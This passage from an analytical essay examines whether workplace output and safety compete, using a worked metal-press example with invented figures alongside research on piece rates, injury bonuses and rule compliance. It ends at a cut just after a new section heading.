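Another way to avoid a separate safety dimension is to put unsafe acts into a category that psychologists already use. Viswesvaran and Ones explain that Murphy puts safety violations under destructive behaviour, along with theft and violence. His other three categories are task performance, interpersonal behaviour and downtime, such as lateness and absence. Under this scheme, a firm that already tracks misconduct needs no extra heading for safety.

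The press operator who ties back the guard is hard to class with employees who steal or fight. Robinson and Bennett, whose work Viswesvaran and Ones also review, define deviant behaviour as voluntary behaviour that breaks important norms and so threatens the organisation or its members. Tying back the guard meets that definition if the firm takes its safety rules seriously. If the foreman ignores the guard and praises the extra parts, it is less clear that the operator is breaking his workplace's norms. The definition also excludes errors, although the press is just as dangerous when the operator forgets the guard.

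This classification does not support the idea that one quality makes workers both productive and safe. Murphy separates destructive behaviour from task performance, so a worker can do well on one and badly on the other. Studies of particular occupations make similar divisions. A large American army project covering 19 entry-level jobs separated technical proficiency from personal discipline. Hunt's analysis of ratings of more than 18,000 employees, mainly in shops, separated hard work and thoroughness from willingness to enforce rules that might annoy a customer, such as checking for shoplifting. Classing unsafe acts as counterproductive behaviour moves them to a different dimension, but that dimension is still separate from output.

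### Safe firms and safe workers

Even if more productive firms were always safer, the most productive workers within a firm might not be the safest. The table gives an example of three metal shops with three press operators each. It lists the parts each operator makes per hour and the percentage of cycles in which he closes the guard.

| Shop | Slowest operator | Middle operator | Fastest operator | Average |
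|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 parts, 70% | 50 parts, 60% | 60 parts, 50% | 50 parts, 60% |
| B | 60 parts, 85% | 70 parts, 75% | 80 parts, 65% | 70 parts, 75% |
| C | 80 parts, 100% | 90 parts, 90% | 100 parts, 80% | 90 parts, 90% |

Shop C maintains its presses well, so they run quickly and the guards rarely jam. Shop A neglects its presses. The correlation between the shops' average output and average compliance is +1. Within each shop, the correlation between operators' output and compliance is −1, because closing the guard takes time and operators who do it less often make more parts. A researcher who pooled all nine operators would find a correlation of about +.50 and might conclude that faster operators are more careful.

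The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between groups. Turner and colleagues warn that findings at one level may not hold at another. The 1928 figures are even further from the individual worker, because they describe changes in whole industries. An industry counted as safe if its accident rate had fallen, even if it was still more dangerous than most.

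Comparing each operator with the average for his own shop solves this problem. In this example, it would reveal the negative relation between output and safety, although in real shops the relation might be positive or absent. An owner deciding which of the three shops to buy could use output as a guide to safety, but a foreman who asked his fastest operator to train newcomers would be choosing the one who most often leaves the guard open.

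## The view that output and safety compete for the same effort

Some economists and safety researchers expect output and safety to compete, because both use the same limited time and attention. Suppose the press operator needs 30 seconds to make a part with the guard closed and 27 seconds with it tied back. In an eight-hour shift he can make 960 parts with the guard closed or about 1,067 with it tied back, 11% more. If the foreman wants more parts and the operator is already working as fast as he can, the easiest way to make them is to save the three seconds he spends on the guard.

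This view predicts that a worker's safety compliance will fall when he comes under more pressure for output on the same machine. Evidence about changes in pressure therefore tests the view more directly than comparisons between firms do.

### Efficiency and thoroughness

In *The ETTO Principle* (short for "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off"), Erik Hollnagel argues that the everyday adjustments that get work done on time are also the ones that sometimes end in accidents. He rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different origins, which accident investigators often seem to make when they look for the error that caused an accident.

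Hollnagel defines the trade-off as one between the time and effort people spend preparing for an activity and the time and effort they spend doing it. People favour thoroughness when safety or quality is the main concern, and efficiency when throughput is. They can never maximise both at once, and an activity will fail without a minimum of each. A press operator, for example, must check the press enough to avoid damaging it, but still leave time to make parts.

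The principle is a useful description of work, but it would be hard to refute, because after an accident almost any omission can be called a choice of efficiency. It also does not specify how many fewer parts a worker makes for each extra minute of checking, or how much risk that minute removes. And preparation does not always reduce output, since an operator who sets out his tools before the shift may make more parts as a result.

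Hollnagel suggests insisting on thoroughness where one part of a system hands over to another and both safety and production depend on the handover. In the metal shop, that might be the change of shift, when an operator takes over a press and needs to know whether its guard works. He thinks requiring thoroughness everywhere would devastate productivity without necessarily making anyone safer.

### Drift towards the boundary

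Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how small adjustments of this kind can add up. He pictures the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically beyond the first, the workload is unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People have considerable freedom inside the space and keep trying slightly different ways of working. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

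Two pressures give this random movement a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from excessive workload. Both also move it towards the safety boundary. The operator may tie back his guard to make more parts or because closing it a thousand times a shift is tiring.

People may not notice how close they are to the boundary. Hazardous workplaces usually have several defences against the same accident, so breaching one has no visible effect. Suppose a closed guard and an emergency stop each fail independently once in every 100 times they are needed, so that both fail together once in 10,000. If the operator ties back the guard, only the stop has to fail for an accident to happen, and the risk is a hundred times higher. But the stop will still work 99 times out of 100, so the operator will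 come to believe that an open guard is harmless. The maintenance fitter, who assumes that operators close their guards, may test the emergency stop less often, and each man's shortcut then makes the other's more dangerous.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrügge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes extra equipment that had made the ship less stable, excess passengers, overloaded trucks, time pressure and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments had each tried to keep costs down in their own area, and none could see the whole operation. He concludes that in such cases the conditions for an accident are already in place. If the crew had avoided the mistake that capsized the ship, another would probably have done so later.

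Rasmussen draws similar conclusions from court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These cases show that drift can precede an accident, but he chose them because they ended in accidents. Other firms may have faced the same pressure for decades without drifting, or may have drifted and then corrected themselves, and the court reports would not include them. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation checks that the account is coherent, but because it is built from Rasmussen's assumptions, it cannot show how often real firms behave this way.

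Rasmussen treats a safety campaign as a third pressure that pushes work back from the boundary while it lasts. When the campaign ends, the pressures of cost and effort remain. A wider safety margin may not help for long either, because people adapt to it and use it up. He prefers making the boundary visible and giving people practice in working near it. He adds that this may also make work more efficient, since it can be safer to work close to a known limit than to require a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

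### A model of paid and unpaid tasks

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their examples include teachers who have to teach both examinable skills and curiosity, and production workers who have to make parts and maintain their machines. The same pattern applies to workers who have to produce output and work safely.

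Let t₁ be the hours of attention an operator gives to output during a shift and t₂ the hours he gives to safety. The employer pays a₁ for each hour of the first and a₂ for each hour of the second. The operator chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is what the effort costs him, expressed in money. It depends only on the total, and each extra hour costs him more than the one before.

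If the worker moves an hour from safety to output, his total hours stay the same, and so does C, the burden of his effort. His pay changes by a₁ − a₂, the difference between the hourly rates for output and safety. When output pays more, he gains from every hour he moves, so he keeps going until t₂, his hours on safety, is zero. He then adds hours of output until the burden of one more would equal its pay, where C′(t₁) = a₁. He is willing to divide his time between output and safety only if the two rates are equal.

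If the employer cannot measure attention to safety, a₂ is zero. Any positive rate for output, a₁, then takes all the operator's attention away from safety. The employer can preserve some attention to safety only by setting a₁ to zero as well, which means paying a flat wage.

A flat wage gives the operator no financial reason to do anything, so this result needs an assumption about unpaid effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to some limit and need extra pay only to go beyond it. Up to that limit, the operator does not mind how he divides his time, so he does what the employer asks. If he disliked any amount of work, he would neither make parts nor take care under a flat wage, while a piece rate would at least get him to make parts. Their proof also assumes that the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the job is worth nothing to the employer if that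 task gets no attention.

The numbers in this example are invented. The operator is content to concentrate for six hours of a shift, and working more or less than that costs him 5(T − 6)² pounds, where T is his total hours of attention. Each hour he gives to output yields parts worth £20. Injuries cost the firm an average of 10(3 − t₂)² pounds a shift, where t₂ is the number of hours he gives to safety. This comes to £90 if he gives safety no attention, £40 for one hour, £10 for two and nothing for three.

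| Pay | Hours on output | Hours on safety | Value of parts | Expected injury cost | Cost of effort | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 4 | 2 | £80 | £10 | £0 | £70 |
| £10 per hour of output | 7 | 0 | £140 | £90 | £5 | £45 |
| £20 per hour of output | 8 | 0 | £160 | £90 | £20 | £50 |
| £20 per hour of either | 6 | 2 | £120 | £10 | £20 | £90 |

The combined gain leaves out wages, which only move money between the firm and the operator. Paying £20 for each hour of output doubles the value of the parts compared with a flat wage, but the combined gain falls from £70 to £50, and no other rate for output alone does better. In the last row, the firm can measure care as reliably as output, so it can pay for both and ask for two hours of safety. This brings the combined gain to £90, so a good measure of care would be worth up to £20 a shift in this example.

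A piece rate is sometimes better than a flat wage. If injuries cost half as much, the best piece rate gives a combined gain of £95 and the flat wage only £80, even though a firm paying the flat wage would still want an hour of care. Whether to give up piece rates depends on how much harm neglecting a task can do and how much extra work the piece rate brings.

Operators on piece rates do not ignore safety altogether, partly because they could be injured themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that someone who owns the equipment he works with may be too careful with it unless he has a strong incentive to produce, whereas an employee may neglect equipment that belongs to the firm. Similarly, an operator has more reason to protect his own hands than to protect the firm's press or the cleaner, because the harm to them does not fall entirely on him. By extension, piece rates should reduce safety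 participation, which mainly protects other people, more than they reduce the precautions that protect the worker himself.

The all-or-nothing result comes from treating an hour of one task as a perfect substitute for an hour of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If output can be measured without error, safety cannot be measured at all, and the worker still does some of both, the best rate for output is

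a₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on output and on safety. C₁₂ is how much extra work on output raises the cost of the next bit of effort on safety, and C₂₂ is how much extra work on safety raises that same cost. Suppose B₁ is £20 and B₂ is £30. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the best rate of pay for output is £5. If it is minus one half, so that working on output makes safety easier, the best rate is £35. For example, an operator who cleans his press to make it run faster may also prevent the jams that tempt people to reach inside it. Paying him for output would encourage safer work.

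Besides changing the pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measured work to one person and the unmeasured work to another. The firm could have a fitter on a flat wage maintain the guards. It could also restrict what the operator can do, for example with a switch that stops the press whenever the guard is open.

### Piece rates and injuries

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that workers on generous piece rates tend to overwork and ruin their health. Bender, Green and Heywood tested this idea in *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (2012), using answers from 34,044 private-sector employees in European surveys from 2000 and 2005. About 13% of them received piece rates or productivity payments. Of these workers, 14.4% reported being injured by their work, compared with 7.5% of the others.

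Employers tend to use piece rates for repetitive tasks that are easy to count. These tasks may be more dangerous however workers are paid, so the raw difference in injuries may reflect the work rather than the pay. Bender and colleagues therefore controlled for occupation, industry, hours, job tenure, monotony, repetition and nine hazards, including heavy loads, cold and smoke. Among manual workers, those on piece rates were still about five percentage points more likely to be injured. Among non-manual workers, the difference was only 1.4 points in a simpler analysis.

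Other results suggest that the incentive itself matters. Profit sharing, which barely rewards an individual for working faster, was not associated with more injuries. Among manual workers who could set their own pace and choose the order of their tasks, piece rates were associated with an injury risk 8.1 points higher, compared with 4.2 points for those with less freedom. This pattern would be expected if piece rates caused injuries, because they can change behaviour only where workers have some choice about how they work.

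Controlling for how fast and how long people worked hardly changed the estimate. This counts against the simplest explanation, that piece rates cause injuries by making people hurry. Bender and colleagues suggest that workers may also neglect activities that earn nothing, such as maintaining machines or taking breaks, as the multitask model predicts. But workers' own descriptions of their speed are crude, so hurrying could matter more than these controls suggest.

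Each survey questioned different people, so researchers cannot use the results to separate the effect of piece rates from differences in who accepts them. People who don't mind risk may choose piece-rate jobs, which would make the effect look larger than it is. People who rarely get hurt may also choose these jobs, because they can earn the extra money at less risk, and this would make the effect look smaller. Bender and colleagues tried to address this by using precise quality standards to predict which jobs would have piece rates, and the link with injury remained. Their method works only if such standards have no other connection with injury, which is hard to establish.

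Artz and Heywood (2015), in *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, used American data that followed the same people over time. Comparing the same worker at different times removes lasting differences in how careful workers are, and doing so within the same employer also removes lasting differences between firms. Injury risk rose substantially when manual workers moved to piece rates and bonuses. Something else about the job that changed at the same time, such as a new machine or more orders, could still explain the rise.

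Research on British workplaces gives similar results for harm that develops gradually. DeVaro and Heywood (2017), in *Performance pay and work-related health problems*, compared the same workplaces in 2004 and 2011. Workers had more bone, muscle and joint ailments in workplaces that used individual performance pay, even after allowing for lasting differences between workplaces. A worker who skips breaks to make more parts, for example, may be more likely to strain their back.

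Bender and colleagues also review studies of particular trades. Swedish loggers had significantly more accidents on piece rates than on hourly pay. In Canada, heart rate measurements showed that tree cutters on piece rates worked much harder on easier plots, where they could make money quickly. Most American long-distance truck drivers are paid by the mile, so they may earn nothing while waiting to unload or checking their brakes. One study found that truck drivers on hourly pay were less likely to have accidents or break safety standards, even after allowing for training, vehicle type and miles driven.

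The effect of pay on safety is hard to isolate. In trucking, for example, a firm that pays by the hour may also train its drivers better. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) considered how pay and conditions affect drivers' safety. According to Safety+Health, it notes that training, safety culture, equipment and road conditions also affect safety, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of any one factor, and that carriers treat much of the necessary data as proprietary.

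### Pressure without piece rates

An employer can reward output without a piece rate. Suppose the metal shop announces that it will lay off some of its operators, and everyone expects the slowest to go. Losing his job would cost the press operator £6,000. If working with the guard open for the next month lowers his chance of being laid off by ten percentage points, it is worth £600 to him, although his wage has not changed. If he expects the foreman to dismiss people who break safety rules, he has an incentive to keep the guard closed. In the multitask model, the effect of threatened layoffs on safety therefore depends on how workers think the firm will choose whom to lay off.

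Pressure may also come from the firm's costs. Davies, Park and Stansbury (2024), in *Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries*, used all Californian workers' compensation claims from 2000 to 2019. They found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased the injury rate by 11% in a local occupation fully exposed to the minimum wage. MIT Sloan's *Minimum Wage Increases and Workplace Injuries* puts the effect at two to three more injuries a year per 1,000 low-wage workers.

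A minimum wage does not pay anyone more for working faster. If injury claims rise with it, one possible explanation is that managers respond to the higher wage bill by asking for more work per hour or spending less on safety, which would be close to Rasmussen's account of cost pressure. Another is that higher wages increase the compensation injured workers can claim, so more of them claim. The number of claims depends on both how many people get hurt and how many of them report it.

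### Bonuses for low injury counts

If workers are paid for output but not for safety, an obvious solution is to pay them for safety too. Firms already keep records of injuries, so the cheapest scheme is a bonus for any period in which nobody reports one. But workers can earn this bonus either by avoiding injuries or by not reporting them.

Suppose the firm offers the press operator £200 for every three months without a recorded injury. At the injury rates in the earlier example, his chance of an injury in any three months is about 0.25% with the guard closed and 2.5% with it tied back. Closing the guard on every cycle for three months therefore raises his expected bonus by only about £4.50, which gives him very little reason to do it. If he cuts his hand, he can keep the £200 only by hiding the injury, which gives him a strong reason not to report it.

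A bonus for the whole crew adds pressure from colleagues. If 20 people each lose £200 when one of them reports an injury, the report costs the crew £4,000. A worker with a cut hand will know this, and so will a foreman who is in the scheme.

Injury records can improve a great deal without anyone being safer. Suppose a crew averages one injury every three months, and injuries follow a Poisson distribution. If the crew reports every injury, it has a 37% chance of a clean record in any three-month period. If it hides half of its injuries, the chance rises to 61%, the same as if the number of injuries had halved. A manager who sees only the injury log cannot tell whether the crew had fewer injuries or reported fewer.

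Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for a performance measure that may also respond to things the employer does not want, such as manipulating the accounts. The best incentive is then weaker, because it has to balance the real effort it encourages against the waste. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her class answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating, so her students' marks no longer measured what she had taught them.

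An auditor can check for hidden injuries by comparing the firm's log with clinic records or by interviewing workers in private. A drop in recorded minor injuries with no drop in serious ones also suggests that people have stopped reporting, because a worker can hide a cut but not an amputation. Concealment also harms safety, because a firm that never hears about cut hands will not find out which press is causing them. Researchers who use employers' records may underestimate the harm from output pressure if that pressure also discourages reporting. Bender and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using workers' own answers.

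### Safer work without lower output

Some of the evidence does not fit a simple trade-off. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, studied a large American trucking firm that raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39.1% in February 1997. Drivers who worked there both before and after the rise crashed less often after it, even allowing for experience.

The firm was J.B. Hunt, which paid its drivers by the mile. In the multitask model, a higher rate per mile should shift drivers' attention from safety to distance. According to *Safety's price*, an article in the trade publication Overdrive, Belzer said that the firm's drivers also covered more miles each after the rise. One explanation is that drivers had more to lose if they lost their jobs over a crash. Another is that a driver who can earn a decent living in fewer hours has less reason to drive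 while tired. The model leaves out both of these effects of higher income.

Some of the figures make the case for higher pay look stronger than it is. Overdrive reports that J.B. Hunt's pay rise of more than ten cents a mile lowered the probability of a crash by 2%, but that a fleet with 10% higher starting pay could reduce it by as much as 34%. The second figure may partly reflect who applies for better-paid jobs. Because the study covers a single firm, other changes there in the same period could explain some of the improvement.

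Profit is also distinct from output. Bender and colleagues cite Freeman and Kleiner's 2005 study of an American shoe manufacturer, in which simulations linked piece rates to much higher compensation costs for injured workers. When the firm gave up piece rates, output fell but profit margins rose, helped by lower compensation payments and smaller stocks of unfinished goods. Such a firm has no financial reason to prefer the faster, more dangerous method, but the trade-off between output and safety remained because its workers made fewer shoes.

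Better equipment or organisation can improve both output and safety, as may have happened in the British factories that gave their workers more control. But once the equipment is in place, an operator still has to choose between working safely and producing more. Suppose the metal shop replaces a guard that takes three seconds to close by hand with one that closes itself in one second. An operator who always uses the guard can now make about 1,030 parts a shift instead of 960. Tying it back would still raise his output to 1,067, a gain of about 4%, compared with 11% for the old guard.

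## The view that following rules is not the same as working safely

The argument that output competes with safety is based on the assumption that following the rules is the safe way to work. Some safety researchers dispute this. Rules can be incomplete, outdated or contradictory, and a worker who follows a bad one may get hurt.

The metal shop might have a rule, written for its old presses, that operators must cut the power before clearing a jam. On the new presses the power also holds the ram up, so cutting it lets the ram sink unless the operator has first swung a safety block underneath. An operator who cuts the power and reaches in without the block in place follows the rule but may lose a hand, while one who leaves the power on until the block is in place breaks the rule. A supervisor who measures safety by compliance will misjudge both operators.

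### Two models of rules

In *Working to rule, or working safely*, Hale and Borys reviewed research on workplace safety rules from 1986 onwards and found two ways of thinking about them. In model 1, rules are fixed and comprehensive limits that managers impose on workers, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In model 2, rules are local and change over time, and workers are the experts, with much of their competence lying in adapting rules to unforeseen situations.

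A foreman may find that an operator has left the power on during a jam. If the foreman equates safety with following rules, he retrains or disciplines the operator. If he sees them as different, he asks what the operator knows about the press that the author of the rule did not. This second view also makes safety depend partly on technical skill, because an operator has to understand his press to know when a rule does not suit it.

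*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) reviews research which found that managers tend to think in terms of model 1 and operators in terms of model 2. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues looked for adaptations in a Dutch air force squadron with 55 staff and about 30 aircraft. From interviews with 12 people, they compiled 33 scenarios in which safety, output, training and compliance conflicted. For instance, requesting land to train on took at least two weeks of paperwork. Squadron members had begun to put all the necessary information on a single page, which broke no rule and made the squadron more productive.

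Some of the squadron's other routines did conflict with the wording or purpose of a rule. People passed them on informally, and Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tested them for new risks. They conclude that organisations would handle such conflicts better if they adopted model 2, alone or alongside model 1. Their evidence on safety is too weak to support this conclusion. They chose the squadron because they expected it to be good at improvising, and they relied on interviewees' accounts to judge whether each routine made the work riskier. A routine that raised the chance of a crash from one in a million flights to one in 100,000 would look harmless in such accounts.

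### Why detailed rules have exceptions

In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams sort rules by how much they let the person following them decide. A goal, such as having no injuries at the presses, leaves the method open. A process rule requires people to work out a method in a set way, such as by assessing the risks before starting a new task. An action rule specifies the behaviour itself, such as closing the guard on every cycle.

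Action rules are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check that a guard is closed without waiting for an accident. But a firm needs many action rules to cover what a single goal covers, and they have more exceptions. Hale and colleagues warn that following an action rule can be dangerous in some circumstances. When an accident happens although nobody broke a rule, investigators often blame a gap in the rules, and the usual response is to add another action rule.

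When many rules apply to a job, at least one will sometimes be wrong for the circumstances, even if each is a good rule. Suppose 50 rules apply, each suits 99% of situations, and the exceptions are independent. The chance that all 50 suit the job is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so about four jobs in ten would have at least one unsuitable rule.

Styrvold and Olsen (2025) interviewed eight skilled workers at a Norwegian offshore oil and gas firm for *Navigating Compliance Behavior*. Most felt burdened by the number of procedures, and one admitted to choosing among them by how useful they seemed. Some called procedures outdated, incorrect or even dangerous, although others said they had become shorter and clearer. The workers said a heavy workload left them too little time to read the procedures and keep up with changes. They did not blame pressure for output, and some had been praised for putting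 compliance before production. All eight said that people generally followed the safety-critical procedures, so their complaints are not a case for ignoring rules where the danger is greatest.

### Everyday adjustment and working to rule

If everyday adjustments lie behind both successes and failures, as Hollnagel argues in his account of the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, then most work goes well because people adjust what they do to the conditions they find. Instructions never describe those conditions completely, so workers have to decide for themselves how to handle what the instructions leave out.

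An investigator who studies only accidents cannot tell whether they are more likely when workers break rules. Hu, Jimmieson and White (2022), in *Understanding compliance with safe work practices*, note that researchers repeatedly find violations among the main causes of accidents. But suppose investigators find a violation in 80% of a firm's accidents. If workers also break a rule in 80% of the jobs that go well, jobs with a violation are no more likely to end in an accident. If they break a rule in only 40% of the jobs that go well, jobs with a violation are about six times as likely to end in an accident.

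Working to rule is a form of industrial action in which employees do exactly what their rules and contracts require and nothing more. It can disrupt work because following the rules is not always enough to get the work done. Suppose that only the fitter may clear jams in a metal shop, but operators usually clear the small ones themselves. Each press jams ten times a shift, and the fitter needs 15 minutes to arrive and clear each jam. An operator who works to rule loses two and a half hours of an eight-hour shift, and more if several presses jam at once.

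Perkbox's *Getting to grips with work-to-rule action*, a guide for employers, describes a dispute in schools in England and Wales between September 2012 and March 2013. Two unions advised teachers not to cover for absent colleagues, answer emails outside working hours, do photocopying or run extracurricular activities. The teachers were withdrawing voluntary help more than they were applying regulations to the letter. The dispute therefore illustrates how much schools rely on contextual performance, but it offers little evidence about whether the schools' rules were sound.

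Working to rule is also better evidence about output than about safety. During a dispute, the metal shop would make fewer parts, but its operators would put their hands in the presses less often. To show that adjustment keeps people safe, researchers would have to find that injuries rise when workers stop adjusting.

### Deep and surface compliance

People can follow even a good rule without working safely. Hu, Yeo and Griffin (2020), in *More to safety compliance than meets the eye*, distinguish deep compliance from surface compliance. Workers who comply deeply follow a procedure to keep the workplace safe, and make the effort this takes. Workers who comply on the surface want to meet the firm's requirements with as little effort as possible, so they concentrate on looking compliant. The distinction comes from research on emotional labour, which separates a waiter who tries to feel friendly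 from one who only puts on a smile.

Hu, Jimmieson and White describe an ethnographic study by Borys in which employees had to complete a risk analysis. They ticked the boxes without thinking through the hazards, because they did not believe that doing so made them safer. An auditor would not have detected this by counting the completed forms.

Hu, Yeo and Griffin tested the distinction between deep and surface compliance with a two-wave survey of workers whose jobs involved following safety procedures. One survey item for deep compliance was "I tried to work safely by foreseeing how my actions could impact safety". Workers who reported more deep compliance had fewer accidents, injuries and near misses, while those who reported more surface compliance had more. Workers who thought managers were committed to safety reported more deep compliance and less surface compliance. Those who expected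 punishment for breaking rules also reported more deep compliance. The researchers had predicted that punishment would affect surface compliance too, but they found no such link, which doesn't fit the view that strict enforcement mainly produces box-ticking.

Surface compliance is weakly associated with harm. Omidi, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the relationships among safety leadership, safety climate, psychological contract of safety*, report Hu, Yeo and Griffin's correlation as .16, so the two share less than 3% of their variance. Surface compliance may also not be the cause, since workers in dangerous jobs may have more accidents and also tick more boxes because they have more forms to fill in.

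Omidi and colleagues surveyed 205 male workers at an Iranian steel company and found a result that seems to contradict the earlier one. Surface compliance had a correlation of −.10 with accidents, injuries and near misses, compared with −.15 for deep compliance. They describe the −.10 as significant in the text of the paper but not in the table, and with 205 people it is too small to distinguish from zero. They also measured surface compliance with statements from Neal and Griffin's ordinary compliance scale, including "I use the correct safety procedures for carrying out my job". A worker who complies deeply would agree with that too, so the study is not a fair test of whether surface compliance does harm.

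Later studies have looked mainly at what leads to each kind of compliance. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 239 workers for *Modeling antecedents of safety compliance of construction workers in Australia*. Those with more emotional intelligence and more awareness of their surroundings reported more deep compliance and less surface compliance. Hiep and Hien (2025) surveyed 549 Vietnamese garment and footwear workers for *Examining the antecedents of deep safety compliance and surface safety compliance*. Those who considered procedures useful and easy to use also reported more deep compliance and less surface compliance. Workers were more likely to see procedures this way if managers involved them in decisions and colleagues supported them.

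Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Creating a safe haven during the crisis*, interviewed 14 people at a Chinese restaurant group about its Covid-19 precautions. They describe deep compliance as a process in which staff become aware of a risk, come to see the precautions as useful, adapt their behaviour and eventually make the new behaviour part of how they work. The study helps explain how deep compliance might develop, but adds no evidence about whether deep compliance prevents injuries.

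Questionnaires are an awkward way to study surface compliance, because people who want to look compliant at work may also want to look compliant in a survey. Keiser and Payne (2019), in *Are employee surveys biased*, estimate that impression management (trying to make a good impression) accounts for up to a third of the variance in the relationships between safety measures. In their sample of oil and gas personnel, it accounted for 11%. Observers would only partly solve the problem, because they can see that an operator has closed a guard but not why.

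Tristan Casey, who worked on the restaurant study, went further in a talk described in Donesafe's *Rethinking Compliance*. He argued that good compliance includes knowing when and how to adapt a rule safely. But the press operator who tied back his guard could also claim that he was adapting a rule safely.

### What experience does not teach

Critics of adaptation reply that workers often misjudge which rules they can safely change. As in Rasmussen's account of drift, a shortcut that usually succeeds can come to seem harmless. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), an ethnography of road maintenance, describes risks that people underestimated even though the outcomes were known.

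Local experts may also not know why a rule exists. Suppose a shop bans solvents near its presses, but an operator finds that a splash of solvent frees a jammed part in seconds. He knows his press better than the person who wrote the ban, but he may not know that the ventilation carries fumes from his corner to the welding bay.

Research by Susan Silbey, reported by MIT Sloan, found that laboratory scientists often relied on their own expertise to judge, case by case, whether safety rules were appropriate. Where no regulation covered a hazard, they made their own rules and expected people to follow them. People who trust their own judgement still seem to see value in rules that limit other people's.

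In a train fire at Meudon, France, in 1842, following the rules was not the same as acting safely. *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, by Le Coze and Journé, recounts that the controller locked the carriage doors after departure. The train crashed and caught fire, many passengers could not get out, and 55 died. Railway staff afterwards stopped locking the doors.

The rule presumably existed to stop passengers falling from a moving train. A controller would have struggled to judge it from experience, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that unlocked doors lead to one fatal fall in every 100,000 journeys. Suppose also that a fire breaks out once in every 2 million journeys and kills 40 more people if the doors are locked. Over 2 million journeys, locking the doors prevents 20 deaths and causes 40.

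A controller who works on 1,800 trains a year for 30 years makes 54,000 journeys. If he left the doors unlocked, he would have about a 42% chance of seeing a passenger fall to their death. His chance of ever seeing a fire is less than 3%. Most controllers would therefore wrongly conclude from experience that locked doors are safer. A railway that pooled reports from all its trains would probably discover the mistake much sooner. This is an argument for letting people with wider information write the rules, even though the rule in this case was bad.

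Once the carriages were burning, any controller could see that the doors should be open, but he might not have been able to reach them. Permission to use his judgement would not have been enough. Doors that stay shut in normal running but have an emergency handle for passengers would protect against both falls and fires.

### When strict rules are better

Whether workers should be free to depart from a rule depends on how often the rule is wrong and how well they can recognise when it is. Let *w* be the share of situations in which the rule is wrong, and *c* the share of those that workers recognise. Let *e* be the share of the remaining situations in which they depart from the rule by mistake. H₁ is the harm from following a wrong rule and H₂ the harm from departing from a right one. Discretion does less harm than strict compliance if

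w × c × H₁ > (1 − w) × e × H₂

Suppose workers recognise 80% of the situations where a rule is wrong, but also depart from it in 5% of the situations where it is right. If a mistaken departure does as much harm as following a wrong rule, letting workers use discretion is safer than requiring them to follow the rule only when the rule is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If a mistaken departure does ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 38%.

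Discretion also works better when mistakes show quickly. An operator who sets the wrong feed speed spoils a part at once and learns from it, but a fitter who skips an emergency stop test may not find out for years that the stop has failed. If quick feedback reduces mistaken departures from a rule from 5% to 1%, and wrongly departing from the rule does as much harm as wrongly following it, discretion is better than following the rule once the rule is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

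Firms can rarely measure these quantities, but some cases are clear. Electricians should turn the power off before working on a circuit, because the rule is seldom wrong and one mistake can kill. Hu, Jimmieson and White point out that clients do not always appreciate the need to turn it off. They surveyed 386 Australian electrical workers and measured their compliance three months later. The strongest predictor was workers' confidence that they could comply, followed by their belief that the practices were useful. Among the most confident workers, that belief made no significant difference. A firm might therefore improve compliance with a strict rule by making it easier to follow, even if some workers doubt its value.

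Hale and colleagues observe strong pressure to write action rules for emergencies, when people have little time to decide, but note that workers need their own expertise in novel situations that no suitable rule covers. A novel emergency is harder because it calls for expertise and leaves little time to use it.

Andrew Hopkins, a safety researcher whose views AMSJ's *Rules* summarises, thinks firms have moved too far from rule-compliance towards managing risks case by case. He accepts that firms need both approaches, but argues that workers need the simplicity of rules. The article adds that rules should be specific, because people are more likely to treat a broad one as optional. This is compatible with the point that detailed rules have more exceptions, because a rule can prescribe an exact action and still apply only in limited circumstances. For example, a rule to keep the guard closed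 while the ram is moving has fewer exceptions than a rule to keep it closed at all times.

These arguments do little to justify a press operator tying back the guard on his machine. The rule against it was written for exactly his situation, and he could lose a hand in an accident.

When a rule looks wrong and a mistake would be serious, a worker can often stop and ask. In the second part of *Working to rule or working safely* (2013), Hale and Borys propose that firms continually monitor and revise their rules through regular discussions between workers and supervisors, who then consult technical, safety and legal experts. An operator who reported that cutting the power lets the ram sink could then get the rule changed for everyone, whereas a private workaround would protect only him. Hale and Borys offer this framework for testing in the field. The offshore workers' experience suggests that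 it could fail if firms don't involve workers in changing the rules. Their firm usually just told them about changes to procedures, which made them less willing to help improve the procedures later.

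## Whether task performance and safety have different causes

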